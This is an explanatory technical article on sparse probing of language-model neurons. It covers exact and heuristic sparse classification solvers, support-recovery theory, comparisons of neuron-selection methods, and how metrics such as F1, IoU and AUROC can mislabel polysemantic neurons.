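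In the published version of *Sparse classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2021) added a randomised way of generating cuts, which made the hardest problems 2 to 10 times faster to solve. On synthetic data with 50,000 variables, their algorithm could prove in less than a minute that a set of five variables was optimal.

### When is the best set the true set?

Bertsimas and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the true set will be the best one if there are enough examples. Researchers call this *support recovery*, because the support of a classifier is the set of variables with nonzero weights. The assumptions are:

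- The *p* variables are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the examples are independent of each other.
- Exactly *k* variables matter, all with a weight of 1, and *p* is at least 2*k*.
- The label is the sign of the sum of these *k* variables plus normally distributed noise with variance σ².
- The learner knows *k* and picks the *k* variables whose sum gives the wrong sign on the fewest training examples.

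The theorem then gives a threshold *n*₀ below *C*(2 + σ²) *k* log(*p* − *k*) for some constant *C*. With *n* > *n*₀ examples, the probability that any wrong set makes as few errors as the true one is at most exp(−(*n* − *n*₀)/(2π²*k*(2 + σ²))).

The proof starts from the error rate of a wrong set. If it contains *l* of the *k* true variables, it misclassifies an example with probability

(1/π) arccos(*l*/√(*k*(*k* + σ²)))

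For *k* = 30 and no noise, the error rate is 50% for a set with none of the true variables, 33% for a set with 15 of them, 8% for a set with 29, and zero for the true set. With enough examples, the observed error rates are so close to these values that even the best-scoring wrong set is unlikely to match the true one. The number of wrong sets is enormous, but it enters the bound only through a logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 variables raises the bound on *n*₀ by only about a third.

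The theorem doesn't specify *C*, so we can't use it to calculate how many examples are needed. It also concerns minimising the number of errors, whereas the algorithm minimises the logistic or hinge loss. The algorithm uses these losses because the number of errors is not a convex function of the weights, so the dual argument doesn't work for it.

Neuron activations break most of the assumptions:

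- **Normal distribution.** The nonlinear function in the MLPs that Gurnee and colleagues studied turns strongly negative inputs into values near zero, which produces a large spike there.
- **Independent variables.** Neurons are often correlated, as in the model that Cavus and colleagues examined. If two neurons are exact copies, no amount of data can show which one belongs to the "true" set.
- **Independent examples.** Many examples come from the same text. The part-of-speech data of Gurnee and colleagues contain 281,044 tokens from only 1,438 sequences.
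- **A fixed number of equally important variables.** For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues usually found one to five neurons that predicted the word notably better than the rest, but the other neurons in the top 50 still predicted it well. There may be no clear boundary between neurons that represent the word and neurons that don't.
- **Labels that come from the variables.** In the theorem, the true variables determine the label. A verb is in the past tense whatever the network's activations are, so the label alone doesn't define a true set of neurons.

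The algorithm can still find the set with the lowest objective value when these assumptions fail, because its proof of optimality doesn't depend on them. But the theorem then doesn't support the conclusion that this set is the only one that represents the concept.

### Faster searches without a proof

Improving a set by exchanging one variable at a time takes less computation. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) do this in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*. They add a fixed penalty for each variable used instead of limiting the number of variables to *k*. Their method removes one variable from the set, looks for a better replacement, and stops when no exchange it tries lowers the objective.

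Most of the speed comes from avoiding unnecessary calculations. For each possible replacement, the method first computes a lower bound on the objective from two trial weights, one on each side of the best weight. If this bound is above the best objective so far, the method skips the variable without finding its exact weight. It also uses a queue to postpone checking variables for which it has repeatedly failed to find a replacement, since these probably belong in the set. Liu and colleagues report that their algorithms are generally 2 to 5 times faster than earlier ones. On a credit dataset with 1,917 yes-or-no variables and about 10,000 examples, the algorithms produced a 19-variable model in under five seconds.

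Exchanges can correct some mistakes of greedy selection. In the eight-example problem with γ = 1, replacing neuron 1 in the pair {1, 2} with neuron 3 gives the optimal pair. But to save time, Liu and colleagues test each replacement with the other variables' weights held fixed. If neuron 2 keeps its weight of 0.31, this exchange appears to worsen the objective from 0.92 to 1.41, although retraining both weights improves it to 0.80. A fast search can therefore stop at a set that a single exchange would improve. Liu and colleagues suggest using their result as the starting point for an exact solver, which can improve it or prove it optimal.

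*Learning Sparse Classifiers* (Dedieu, Hazimeh and Mazumder, 2021) presents both fast and exact algorithms. The fast algorithms adjust one weight at a time and search among nearby sets. The exact algorithm, which can handle about 50,000 variables, solves a series of smaller problems, each of which forces only a few of the selection values to be exactly 0 or 1. *El0ps* (2025) is a Python toolbox with an exact solver for problems that penalise the number of nonzero weights.

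### Exact solvers on graphics processors

How fast a branch-and-bound search runs depends on how tight its lower bounds are. The usual way to compute a bound is to let the selection values *s*ⱼ be fractions between 0 and 1. If no weight may exceed 10 in size, a simple version requires only that |*w*ⱼ| ≤ 10*s*ⱼ. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 then needs a selection value of just 0.01, so a hundred such neurons count as one toward the limit of *k*, and the resulting bound can be far too low.

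The *perspective relaxation* reduces this problem by replacing *w*ⱼ² in the L2 penalty with *w*ⱼ²/*s*ⱼ. A fully selected neuron has the same penalty as before. But for the neuron with a weight of 0.1 and a selection value of 0.01, the term rises from 0.01 to 1, so spreading the selection over many neurons leads to a much larger penalty.

In *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025) developed a method that often computed this bound 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. GLMs are generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The method relies mainly on multiplying matrices by vectors, which graphics processors do well. In *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) extended it to every step of the branch-and-bound search and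 proved that the error in the bound shrinks by at least a constant factor per round of computation.

These methods processed one group of sets at a time. Liu and Lodi (2026, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*) process many groups together. The table shows their results for logistic regression with ten selected variables, on synthetic data with as many examples as variables and a correlation setting of 0.9. Percentages show the remaining gap between the best objective value and the lower bound when a solver reached the three-hour time limit. OKGLM is the earlier solver that processes one group at a time.

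| Variables | Gurobi | MOSEK | OKGLM | Liu and Lodi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 7% | 70% | Solved in 4,348 s |
| 1,000 | 42% | 9% | 70% | Solved in 474 s |
| 4,000 | 50% | 11% | Solved in 10,361 s | Solved in 80 s |
| 16,000 | 33% | Out of memory | Solved in 7,790 s | Solved in 101 s |

The new solver took longest on the smallest problem, probably because that problem also had the fewest examples. Bertsimas and colleagues saw the same effect of sample size. OKGLM's gaps look somewhat worse than they should because it stops some of its bound calculations early.

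On a real dataset with 89,989 variables, the new solver proved a set of five variables optimal in 34 seconds and a set of 45 in 37 minutes. Neither dataset contains neuron activations, which may be harder. But the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has only 16,384 neurons per layer, so an exact search over a whole layer may now be feasible without first reducing it to 50 neurons.

The solver can also list every set of neurons whose objective value is close to the optimum. Together, these sets are called the *Rashomon set*. To find them, the solver discards a group only if its lower bound is more than, say, 20% above the best objective value. If too many sets qualify, it can keep a chosen number of the best ones.

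For neurons, this list may be more informative than the optimal set alone, because it shows whether the choice of neurons is nearly arbitrary. In the eight-example problem with γ = 1, the sets within 20% of the optimum are {2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Each neuron appears in two of these sets, including neuron 1, which is not in the optimal pair {2, 3}.

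## Do provably optimal neuron sets predict better than quickly chosen ones?

Provably optimal neuron sets predicted only slightly better than quickly chosen ones in a comparison that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2023. They tested six selection methods on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 concepts, such as parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in a text. They used each method to choose one to eight neurons per layer for each concept. For every method, they then trained a new logistic regression probe on the chosen neurons and measured its F1 score on held-out data. The table gives averages over models and concepts, using the best layer in each case.

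| Method | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 s |

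Optimal sparse probing had the highest average score for sets of two to five neurons, but choosing neurons by L1 weights did better for six or more. Mean difference was about 180 times faster than optimal sparse probing and never scored more than 1.2 percentage points lower. The two leading methods at each size were within 1% of each other, but with eight neurons mean difference was 1.6 percentage points behind L1 weights. Gurnee and colleagues' statement that the top methods are always within 1% of each other therefore holds only for the top two.

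The difference looks larger when we count neurons. Five neurons chosen by optimal sparse probing predicted as well as eight chosen by mean difference. Someone who only needs a detector for French text can use three more neurons, but someone who wants to know how few neurons are enough would get a different answer from each method.

Eight random neurons scored 0.755, still well below the score of a single neuron chosen by mean difference. Two features of the set-up probably raised the random scores. The random neurons presumably came from the 1,024 in each layer that had passed the mean-difference filter. Gurnee and colleagues also took the best of 6 to 32 layers by held-out score, which gave random neurons many chances to score well by chance.

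### How can an optimal set score lower?

Optimal sparse probing minimises the hinge loss on the training data plus an L2 penalty, whereas the table reports held-out F1. A set of neurons can be the best by one measure and not by the other, even on the same data. Suppose there are 20 examples, half of them with the concept, and two neurons to choose from:

- Neuron A has an activation of 2 on all ten examples with the concept and 0 on nine of the ten without it. On the remaining example it jumps to 11.
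- Neuron B also has activations of only 0 and 2, but it is wrong on two examples with the concept and one without it.

A probe on neuron A makes one mistake and has an F1 score of 0.95, while a probe on neuron B makes three and scores 0.84. But hinge loss grows with the size of a mistake, so the lowest possible total loss is 11 for A, all from its one large mistake, and 6 for B. With a weak penalty, an exact search for the best single neuron would choose B and prove that choice optimal.

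The scores for single neurons show this effect without any limits on the search. Optimal sparse probing considers 50 neurons, which always include the top neuron by mean difference, and comparing 50 single neurons takes little time. The optimal method should therefore have found a neuron with a training objective at least as good, but its average F1 was 0.001 lower. That gap is negligible, but it means a better training objective did not lead to better predictions.

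The 50-neuron limit probably matters more for larger sets, because the L1 probe could use all 1,024 neurons that passed the first filter, including some that optimal sparse probing never considered. In the largest model, 50 neurons are about 0.3% of a layer.

Gurnee and colleagues also stopped each exact search after 60 seconds. Searches often reached this limit, especially for larger sets, which is consistent with L1 weights starting to perform best at six neurons. A search that runs out of time returns the best set found so far, without proof that it is optimal, so many of the "optimal" sets in the comparison may not be optimal. We can't tell how much the limit reduced performance, because an unproven set may still be the best one, and the comparison doesn't include the share of searches that finished or the remaining optimality gaps.

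### Can an exact search fit the noise?

Even if a search over all the neurons finishes, the set it finds could predict worse on new data than a quickly chosen one. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, studied this problem for linear regression, where the outcome is a number rather than a label. They were responding to simulations in which exact selection of the best *k* variables consistently outperformed the lasso, which uses an L1 penalty.

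In their broader simulations, the result depended on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance the variables explain divided by the variance of the noise. Exact selection generally did better than the lasso when the ratio was high and worse when it was low. The earlier simulations used ratios from about 2 to 10. Hastie and colleagues consider these unrealistic because even at a ratio of 1, a perfect model would explain half the variance, which in their experience is rare for noisy observational data.

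They attribute the result to how aggressively each method fits the training data. Among a huge number of candidate sets, some set is likely to match the noise by chance, and the exact method then uses that set without shrinking its weights. The lasso also chooses variables from the data, but it shrinks their weights, which reduces the effect of fitting noise. When there is little noise, this shrinkage is a disadvantage because it makes the weights of the true variables too small.

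A version of the *relaxed lasso*, which selects variables with an L1 penalty and then undoes some or all of the shrinkage, performed best overall. The L1 method in the neuron comparison is similar, since it selects neurons by their L1 weights and then retrains the probe. Another remedy is to keep the exact search but shrink the weights. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) reports that this predicts better than either exact selection alone or the lasso. The L2 penalty in optimal sparse probing also shrinks the weights.

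This kind of overfitting probably explains little of the neuron comparison, because most of the datasets contained thousands of examples and the exact search chose from only 50 neurons. It would be a more serious concern for a concept with a few hundred labelled examples and a search over a whole layer.

### Does a proof separate ranking from classification?

Gurnee and colleagues say that optimality guarantees address the confusion between ranking quality and classification quality that Antverg and Belinkov described. This is partly right, because a guarantee removes one source of doubt about a low score. When a probe does badly on neurons chosen by a heuristic, either the heuristic missed better neurons or there were none to find. A completed exact search proves that no other set of the same size would have given this probe a lower training objective.

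Exact search would be especially useful for testing claims that a concept is *not* encoded in a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true factual statements from false ones. Probes on small sets did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They concluded that the concept didn't appear to be sparsely represented. However, a heuristic search could have missed a good set of five neurons. A completed exact search over the whole layer could largely rule that out for a linear probe.

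Even a provably optimal set depends on the classifier used to choose it. An exact search with the Gaussian probe would avoid the mistakes of greedy selection, but it would still undervalue neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian. An exact search with a linear probe would miss neurons that are useful only to a nonlinear classifier.

Even two linear classifiers can keep different numbers of genes. On the lung-cancer data of Bertsimas and colleagues, the logistic probe kept 50 genes and the SVM kept 30. They chose the number of genes by cross-validation, separately for each loss, so the data alone don't determine how many genes are "needed".

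The L2 penalty also affects which set is optimal, as in the eight-example problem. Gurnee and colleagues tuned such settings on a small subset of concepts and models, then reused them everywhere. A stronger penalty helps the solver finish sooner, so a researcher might choose the penalty to save time and get different neurons from the same network.

The proof also applies to only one dataset, so more computing time can't correct a poor choice of examples, such as politicians contrasted only with random words.

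The design of the 2023 comparison does more to separate classification accuracy from ranking quality than the optimality guarantee does, because all six methods supplied neurons to the same kind of probe and the comparison included a random baseline. But it used only linear probes, so we can't tell whether the same methods would lead with another classifier.

### Equal scores from different neurons

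A proof that a neuron set is optimal rules out better sets, but not equally good ones. Suppose the solver finds an optimal set of eight neurons, and each has an exact copy elsewhere in the layer. Swapping any neuron for its copy leaves the training objective unchanged, so there are at least 2⁸ = 256 optimal sets, and some pairs of them share no neurons. The proof is correct for whichever set the solver returns, but a researcher would be wrong to call those eight neurons *the* neurons for the concept.

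Real variables are rarely exact copies of each other, but different sets of variables predict almost equally well often enough to matter. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) built simple point scores for estimating whether a breast lesion is malignant, using a method that deliberately produces many nearly optimal models with different variables. Two of the five-variable models shared four variables. The first also used whether the lesion was oval, and the second used whether the patient was at least 45. Their AUROCs on test data were 0.853 and 0.859. Someone who saw only the first model might think that an oval shape was essential to the prediction.

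The same could be true of the neuron comparison, since Gurnee and colleagues report F1 scores but not how much the chosen sets overlap. Mean difference and the F-statistic have identical scores for every size in the table. They may have produced the same set almost every time, or different sets that predict equally well. The methods' best scores may even come from different layers. Averaging over more than 100 concepts can also hide large, opposite differences on individual concepts.

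*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that if many different types of learning algorithm perform about equally well on a dataset, there is probably a large Rashomon set. The near-equal F1 scores are weaker evidence than this rule requires, because they all come from logistic regression probes that differ only in how their neurons were selected.

Methods can also score equally because they select the same neuron. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compared two ways of finding the sparse autoencoder unit that best detects a word's first letter, and the results were nearly identical. In most cases one unit clearly matched the probe, so any reasonable method would probably have found it. Something similar may explain why four of the methods in the neuron comparison scored within 0.001 of each other with a single neuron. With eight neurons, the selections can differ much more,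 especially among the less important neurons.

Researchers could settle the question by listing the near-optimal sets, as Liu and Lodi's solver can, and counting how often each neuron appears. A neuron in nearly all of them is hard to replace, while one in half of them probably has substitutes. Liu and Lodi tried this on synthetic data with 1,000 variables, where the true variables were known and neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.9. Among the 1,000 best sets they kept, the most frequent variables were nearly all true ones. The main exception was variable 599, which took the place of the neighbouring true variable, 600. The two had similar importance scores, which showed that they were nearly interchangeable, and a single optimal set could not have shown this.

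A list like this can also reduce the mismatch between training loss and F1. Liu and Lodi suggest choosing among the near-optimal models by another measure, such as accuracy or AUROC, without running the search again. For neurons, that measure could be F1, as long as the researcher computes it on validation data and keeps the test data for the final score.

However, the near-optimal sets might all be small variations on one another. *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* (2023) instead searches for sets that predict well but differ by a required amount from those already found. A neuron study could use this method to find the best eight neurons that share at most four with the first set. If the second set predicts almost as well, the first set isn't the only place where the layer encodes the concept.

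Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probing, which looks for the smallest adequate set, can miss important neurons because they are redundant in the dataset. They suggest finding these by iterative pruning, which removes the chosen neurons and searches again. An optimal set is therefore not a reliable list of all the neurons that encode a concept, even if it predicts well.

### Screen quickly, then verify

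Fast selection has remained common since 2023. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) uses the mean difference to choose neurons that distinguish ordinary prompts from strings of rare tokens produced by an optimisation algorithm. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also selects by mean difference, on 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mutual information to select autoencoder units. It repeats the selection within each cross-validation fold, so the examples used to compare penalty settings are not used to choose the units.

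Speed is a good reason for this preference. The seven Pythia models have 146 layers in total, so 100 concepts require at least 14,600 searches, one per concept and layer. At the runtimes in the table, 14,600 searches would take 71 minutes with mean difference and nine days with optimal sparse probing.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference for experiments that must be very fast, and optimal sparse probing for those that need a formal guarantee. They also suggest using a fast heuristic to find the relevant layers and neurons, then an exact method to improve the chosen set and verify it. This avoids running an exact search on the many layers where a concept is hard to detect.

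The second stage can be useful even if it runs out of time. If the solver's lower bound is only 2% below the training objective of the quickly chosen set, searching further can reduce that objective by at most 2%.

But the exact method can't select a neuron that the first stage removed, such as one that is useful only in combination with another. The newer solvers would reduce this risk, because they allow a much looser filter or none.

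## Does a high-scoring single neuron encode the concept?

Researchers often name a high-scoring neuron after the concept they were probing for, as in "French neuron" or "tense neuron". The name fits if the neuron is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. But scores differ in how much weight they give each condition, and a labelled dataset rarely contains everything else that activates the neuron.

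### The score determines which neuron comes first

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, and 100 of them have the concept. A neuron "fires" on a token if the neuron's activation is above a threshold. Neuron A fires on 90 of the tokens with the concept and 300 without it. Neuron B fires on 40 with the concept and 10 without it.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (fires, concept present) | 90 | 40 |
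| False alarms (fires, concept absent) | 300 | 10 |
| Misses (silent, concept present) | 10 | 60 |
| Correct silences (silent, concept absent) | 9,600 | 9,890 |

The common scores combine these four counts in different ways:

| Score | Definition | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct silences) / all tokens | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
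| Recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Intersection over union | hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | chance that a random token with the concept outranks a random token without it | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Accuracy is misleading here because the concept is rare. A neuron that never fires would score 99.0%, higher than neuron A's score, although it carries no information.

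Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 and intersection over union (IoU) always rank neurons in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Neuron B scores higher on both.

Neuron A has the higher AUROC. If we treat firing as yes or no and count ties as half, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of concept-free tokens on which the neuron is silent. For neuron A, that is (0.90 + 0.97)/2. Its 300 false alarms are only 3% of the 9,900 concept-free tokens, so they hardly lower AUROC. But they outnumber its 90 hits by more than three to one, so precision is low. Neuron A also has the larger mean difference, 0.87 compared with 0.40 for B, when firing counts as 1 and silence as 0.

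Neuron A is more useful for catching most occurrences of the concept. However, the concept is present only 23% of the time when the neuron fires, so naming the neuron after the concept would be a mistake.

The order can also depend on how common the concept is in the data. If a researcher keeps the 100 tokens with the concept but only 100 random tokens without it, neuron A has about three false alarms and neuron B almost none. F1 is then 0.93 for A and 0.57 for B, although B scores higher on the full text. For these two neurons, B has the higher F1 only when fewer than about 2.2% of tokens have the concept.

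The concept is usually far more common in probing datasets than in ordinary text. In the collections that Gurnee and colleagues used, an average of 11% to 50% of examples had the concept. We can't infer from a high F1 score on such data how often the concept is present when the neuron fires on ordinary text.

### What else makes the neuron fire?

The compound-word experiments of Gurnee and colleagues show how much a dataset can leave out. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", they collected 2,000 short passages ending with the compound, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending with its second word after a different first word. Many individual neurons in early layers separated the compound from the other passages almost perfectly.

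On a wider collection of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probe data could not reveal this because every passage without the compound still contained one of its two words. The data showed that these neurons distinguished "social security" from "social media", but did not test them on phrases with neither word.

A coherent list of the inputs that activate a neuron most is weak evidence that the neuron has a single meaning. The neuron that is active on "prime factors" and "International Coven" responds to far more than its top 20 examples show. The top examples also depend on the text searched. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced their 300 million tokens with 10 billion from another part of the same collection, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that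 the top examples for random directions in activation space form coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section titles. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a random sample of tokens from papers seldom includes any given rare feature, so the probe data contained too few section titles to affect the score.

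A neuron's F1 can be much higher on a sampled dataset than on the full text. Suppose a neuron fires on all 1,000 paper-title tokens and all 1,200 section-title tokens in a text of one million tokens, and on no others. A dataset with the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 3,000 randomly chosen other tokens would contain only about four section-title tokens, so the neuron's F1 would be 0.998. On the full text, its precision would be 0.45 and its F1 would be 0.625.

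The evidence is stronger for some neurons that respond to the language of a text. Gurnee and colleagues found them by averaging each neuron's activation over a passage and probing for the passage's language. A neuron that fires only on French nouns could pass this test, so they also recorded the activation on every token. Some neurons fired almost only in French text, or only in code in a particular programming language. One fired on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

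The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons do not fire on comments. Gurnee and colleagues consider the neurons monosemantic as far as they can tell, but they say this is extremely difficult to prove. A random sample would probably miss a very rare second concept, and a proof would also require a definition of what counts as French.

### Broader and narrower concepts

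A neuron with high recall but low precision may respond to something broader than the concept it is labeled with, while one with high precision but low recall may respond to something narrower.

Gurnee and colleagues describe two such neurons in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they studied. One had high recall but low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns. The other had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other kinds. Both neurons follow grammatical patterns, but neither matches a standard grammatical category.

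Low precision can also mean that a neuron is polysemantic. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, but their false alarms were unrelated phrases rather than examples of a broader concept. A researcher has to look at the false alarms to tell the two cases apart. Precision and recall also depend on the threshold, since raising it usually removes false alarms but causes more misses.

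A neuron's label can be too narrow because the dataset contains only one kind of example. Gurnee and colleagues used athletes' surnames to look for neurons that distinguish athletes by sport. Some neurons seemed to represent footballers or baseball players. But when they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons fired on words about the sport in general. The supposed ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

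### How should we read performance as k grows?

A common next step is to compare probes that use one neuron, two neurons and so on. If a 1-sparse probe does well and adding neurons improves it little, one neuron is enough to separate the examples in that dataset. That neuron may still be polysemantic, as the compound-word neurons were.

If a probe's performance keeps rising as hundreds of neurons are added, the probe has not found a small set that encodes the concept. Gurnee and colleagues saw this for false factual statements. Sparse probes also did badly on prefixes and suffixes, although a probe on the whole layer was fairly accurate. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model does not need dedicated neurons for these, because a token's spelling is fixed and its initial vector can already contain the information.

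The hardest pattern to interpret is a poor 1-sparse probe with a good k-sparse probe for some small k. It may indicate superposition, where several polysemantic neurons together identify the concept. But it may also indicate *composition*, where the concept is built from simpler concepts that each have their own neuron. Composition can take two forms:

- **A union.** A person counts as an athlete if they play any one of several sports, and each sport has its own neuron.
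- **An intersection.** A person is a living female footballer only if all three properties hold, and each property has its own neuron.

For a simple version, suppose that there are five sports with equally many athletes, and that each sport's neuron fires on exactly its own athletes. For the intersection, suppose that each property holds for half the people, independently of the others. If the probe predicts the union when any of its neurons fires, and the intersection when all of them fire, the F1 scores are:

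| Neurons read | Union of five sports | Intersection of three properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | |

Three polysemantic neurons could produce the same scores as the intersection. Each would fire on the concept and on many unrelated phrases, but only the concept would make all three fire together. The activations and labels could be identical in both cases, so no measure of classification performance could distinguish them.

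A union is easier to recognise because only one of the sport neurons fires for each athlete, whereas neurons that share a concept in superposition fire together. Precision and recall also help distinguish the two in this example, since a single sport neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, while a neuron in the intersection has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1.

To distinguish an intersection from superposition, we have to check what each neuron responds to when the full concept is absent. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, which makes an intersection plausible for concepts that combine these properties. For "social security", they found neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases. This test depends on whether a person can see what the other inputs have in common. It can also fail if a model combines neurons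 from several layers, which these probes can't detect because they read one layer at a time.

Even a set of polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work from 2024 in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore rely on further evidence for superposition. They argue that a large language model has learned more people's names than it has neurons, and that there are far more useful word combinations than neurons. Word combinations are also well suited to sharing neurons because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. A neuron shared by "social security" and "prime factors" never has to represent both at once.

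They also built a simplified mathematical model of how a layer could recognise many phrases with few neurons. It predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless several inputs add up. In the Pythia models, this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This is consistent with superposition in those layers, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has counted the concepts they represent.

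The number of neurons needed also depends on the performance measure. For compound words, F1 could be almost perfect with very few neurons, while the logistic loss kept falling as more were added. Additional neurons can widen the gap between activations on positive and negative examples even when a probe already classifies them correctly. Gurnee and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons and then levelled off. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the concept.

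A larger model may need more neurons for a concept because it represents the concept in finer detail. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online. The 1-sparse score for capital letters would then be lower in the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more cases.

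### Which scores can detect a wrong description?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether evaluation scores fall when a neuron's description becomes too narrow or too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on pictures of cats and dogs, and the data contain two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" describes the neuron correctly, but "animal" has the same perfect precision, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" has the same perfect recall as "pet", because the neuron fires on every dog. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so it is the only one of the three metrics that is higher for "pet" than for both other descriptions.

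These are precision and recall in the probing sense, where the neuron predicts the label. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation. For the same reason, they call AUROC "inverse AUC" when the neuron predicts the label.

They turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. The missing labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a 0-to-1 scale, for over 90% of neurons in each test. The researchers ran the tests in eight settings, which differed in model, dataset or layer and included two sizes of the language model GPT-2. They also ran the tests on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

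A separate experiment used neurons whose concept was already known, mostly output neurons that each stand for a particular class or token. It paired every neuron with correct and incorrect descriptions, scored each pair, and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher. A 1 in the table's last column means that every correct pair scored above every incorrect one. The other columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell.

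| Score, in probing terms | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Separates correct from incorrect descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

The failures come mainly from rare concepts. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 with the concept, and a neuron fires on exactly those 100. If we remove the concept label from 50 of them, the neuron appears to have 50 false alarms. Its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but its AUROC falls only to 0.9975. If the concept occurs on one token in a thousand, AUROC falls by about 0.00025, which is too small to count in the test.

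Removing labels has the same effect on the scores as describing a polysemantic neuron by just one of its concepts. AUROC, recall and mean difference are therefore poor at detecting polysemantic neurons when the concept is rare. Mean difference is one of the most common ways to rank neurons, so a neuron can rank first even if most of its activations are unrelated to the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scores that pass both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall). Correlation did best on the neurons with known concepts. In the 10,000-token example, it is 0.45 for neuron A and 0.56 for neuron B, so it is higher for B, as F1 is.

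Cosine similarity's weakness is that it is sensitive to shifts in activation. Adding 1 to every activation in a model that recognises birds reduced the metric's score on the known-concept test from 0.90 to 0.04, although the neurons still held the same information. The recommended AUPRC uses the label to predict the neuron, whereas the average precision described earlier uses the neuron to predict the label. Oikarinen and colleagues call the latter version borderline. It passed with real neurons but failed with simulated ones when half the inputs had the concept.

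How inputs are sampled matters as much as the formula. Some studies of language models compute correlation after drawing half the sample from the inputs that activate the neuron most. Correlation then fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra labels test, because such a sample contains too few inputs that have the concept but don't activate the neuron.

These tests can show that a score is unreliable but can't prove that it is reliable. Results on known concepts also may not apply to neurons in the middle of a network, which don't necessarily correspond to any named concept.

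Newer work does not always use the recommended scores alone. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes polysemantic neurons in language models, correlates predicted activations with actual ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which describes neurons in image models, reports correlation alongside AUROC and average activation. It notes that average activation doesn't measure specificity, since a neuron may fire strongly on many prompts.

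One reason to keep using AUROC is that some labels are incomplete. If researchers compare generated pictures of dogs with ordinary photographs, some of the photographs will also contain dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that AUROC is useful here because it hardly reacts to missing labels, but they advise against relying on it alone. One remedy is to measure recall on the generated pictures and precision on the inputs that activate the neuron most, then combine them into F1.

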